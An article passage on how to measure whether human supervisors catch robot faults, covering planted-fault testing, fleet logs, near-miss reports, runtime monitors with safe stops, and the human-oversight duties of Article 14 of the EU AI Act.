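Even very good supervisors would often fail this test. Supervisors who missed 1 fault in 200, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 percent chance of catching 299 faults in a row. A single miss raises the number of faults needed to 473. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because an inattentive person or a badly placed screen can cause several.

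Comparing two alert schemes takes even longer. Researchers would need about 2,300 faults under each scheme, or about 460,000 hours in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of faults missed from 2 to 1 percent.

Laboratories save time by making faults frequent. At one every five minutes, 299 faults take 25 hours. But someone who expects a fault every five minutes watches differently from someone who has seen none for two weeks, and people detect rare signals less well. A laboratory may therefore measure a low miss rate precisely, and the rate on a real ward could be many times higher.

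Topcu and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem with waiting for real use to supply the hours. Nobody can deploy such systems widely without assurance, but complete assurance requires wide deployment.

### Four partial remedies

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting faults in real work, reading logs from whole fleets, collecting near-miss reports, or running long trials.

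| Method | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | How many faults people catch, and how fast | People watch more closely if the faults are frequent |
| Fleet logs | How often robots ask for help and how long they wait | They omit faults that nobody and no sensor detected |
| Near-miss reports | Unexpected kinds of failure, and what people were doing at the time | They don't show how common a failure is |
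| Long field trials | Behaviour in real work, at the real rate of faults | They produce few faults for their cost |

Airport security software adds pictures of imaginary weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. A hospital could similarly plant faults by making a robot stop as if it were stuck. One planted fault every ten hours would produce 300 in 3,000 hours, but supervisors would then meet eleven times as many faults as before. To estimate how this affects the share they miss, the hospital could plant faults every 5 hours on some wards, every 20 on others and every 80 on the rest. If supervisors missed a larger share as faults became rarer, the hospital could use the trend to estimate the miss rate when only natural faults occur. Alternatively, it could keep planting faults permanently, so that the miss rate it measured would also apply to everyday work. The planted faults would have to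 be harmless, and the hospital could never plant one when a nurse had an emergency.

Fleet logs cover far more hours than any experiment. Robotaxi companies must already have such logs, but they declined to tell the US Senate how often their cars request help. Even complete logs would contain little information about silent failures. If a sprayer doesn't detect that its nozzle is blocked, its log looks normal, so someone would have to inspect a random sample of the fields.

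Near-miss reports have a similar bias, because people can report only what they noticed. A ward that sends in many reports may have unreliable robots or attentive nurses. The reports are still useful for choosing which faults to plant, since planners would otherwise test only the failures they had imagined.

In a long field trial, 50 supervisors could each work with a robot for 600 hours, for a total of 30,000 hours and about 300 faults. Each supervisor would encounter only about six faults, which is too few to judge them individually. The trial would be more useful for checking whether habits measured with planted faults also appear when no faults are planted.

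These methods work best together. The expected rate of harm is the rate of faults, multiplied by the share that supervisors miss, multiplied by the share of missed faults that hurt someone. Suppose logs and inspections show one fault per 100 hours, supervisors miss 5 percent of planted faults, and incident records suggest that 1 missed fault in 50 causes an injury. The expected rate is then one injury per 100,000 hours, which is too low to measure directly in a trial of ordinary size. This estimate is only as reliable as its least certain figure, and for most robots the share of faults that supervisors miss is a guess.

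### Replacing the watcher with a monitor and a safe stop

Engineers could avoid much of this research by relying less on the person and more on a runtime monitor, a separate program or device that checks a robot against fixed limits while it works and makes it stop or retreat when it exceeds one. Unlike a nurse, a monitor can check ten times a second all night.

For a moving cart, the limit might be the distance it needs to stop,

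d = vt + v² / 2a,

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs about 1.4 m. If the monitor detects an obstacle closer than that plus a margin, it should already have slowed the cart down.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe several such designs. A robot for inspecting radioactive rooms has a separate safety system that checks that it obeys its safety rules and corrects it if it doesn't. Its developers use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to show that the safety system behaves as intended. A firefighting drone returns or lands when its battery runs low, and an underwater robot that inspects piers comes to the surface after a fault.

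A simple monitor is much easier to verify than a person or the learned software that drives the robot. Bye points out that a plant can use artificial intelligence without proving it safe, as long as the safety claim rests on conventional backup systems. Relying on such backups probably makes more sense for a delivery cart than asking nurses to be vigilant.

However, a monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has written down and its sensors can measure. Participants in the British workshop warned that errors in a nuclear robot's perception or in its estimate of its own position could lead it to miss an inspection. The robot might photograph the wrong pipe while staying within every speed and distance limit. The proof also depends on assumptions, which for the planned nuclear mission included an accurate map of the inspection points and stable radiation. It doesn't cover what happens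 if those assumptions are wrong.

Stopping isn't always safe either. The pier robot can float to the surface, but a robotaxi that stops at a junction may block an ambulance. Someone also has to deal with the stopped robot. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in eight hours, so if it wrongly triggered once in 100,000 checks, it would stop the robot about three times a shift. Hospital staff would then have to restart the robot instead of watching it, which may be an improvement but still requires someone to be free.

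### When a safety argument may count on a person

A safety argument that relies on a supervisor assumes that she will notice the fault, understand it and act correctly before harm occurs. Employers often support this assumption with a job description or a training certificate, neither of which measures whether she succeeds. A better test would use the staff who will do the work, while they carry out their other duties, and give them only as much time as the hazard allows. Researchers would measure the share of faults the staff correct in time and report it with a lower confidence limit.

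The study should also include runs in which nobody helps the robot. The novices in Jiang and colleagues' study intervened readily, but their robot explored no more than it would have alone, so counting interventions would have credited them with an improvement they didn't make. A safety argument should count only what people add to what the robot and its monitor achieve without them.

The improvement one can claim depends on the number of faults tested. If supervisors catch all 29 faults in a test, an employer can support the claim that they catch at least 90 percent, and a test of that size is feasible. According to Bye, nuclear process control involves failure rates of around one in a million. Supporting such a rate by direct testing would take about three million faults without a miss, so nobody could claim it for a human supervisor on test results alone.

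Designers sometimes multiply the failure rates of a monitor and a person, which is valid only if the two miss faults independently. If the monitor misses 1 percent of faults and the person misses 10 percent, multiplying implies that both will miss one fault in a thousand. But if the person looks at the robot only when the monitor raises an alarm, they will miss every fault the monitor misses, and the true figure is one in a hundred. Researchers can find out which figure is nearer the truth by planting faults that the monitor can't detect. Until an employer has done this, its safety argument should assume that the person will catch none of the faults the monitor misses.

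### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight for some of these systems without saying how to measure it. Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

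- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

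These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 will also apply directly to fewer robots than one might expect. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, so it doesn't apply to the tank gunner. For cars and farm tractors, it leaves the details to existing vehicle laws, and in 2026 lawmakers moved machinery to the same part of the act. So the oversight requirements will probably apply to a delivery cart or a weeding robot only indirectly, through rules that officials make under the Machinery Regulation.

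Where Article 14 does apply, it sets no maximum time between checks, no response time and no minimum share of faults that the person must catch. It also doesn't prohibit the person from doing another job at the same time. This flexibility is reasonable in a law that covers everything from recruitment software to power grids, but it leaves "effectively" undefined. The requirement to remain aware of over-reliance is especially hard to meet in a useful way, because urging people to be attentive had no effect in the vigilance experiments. Even if a provider put a warning in the manual and a stop button on the nurse's phone, a regulator would still need a measured catch rate to judge whether she could use the button in time.
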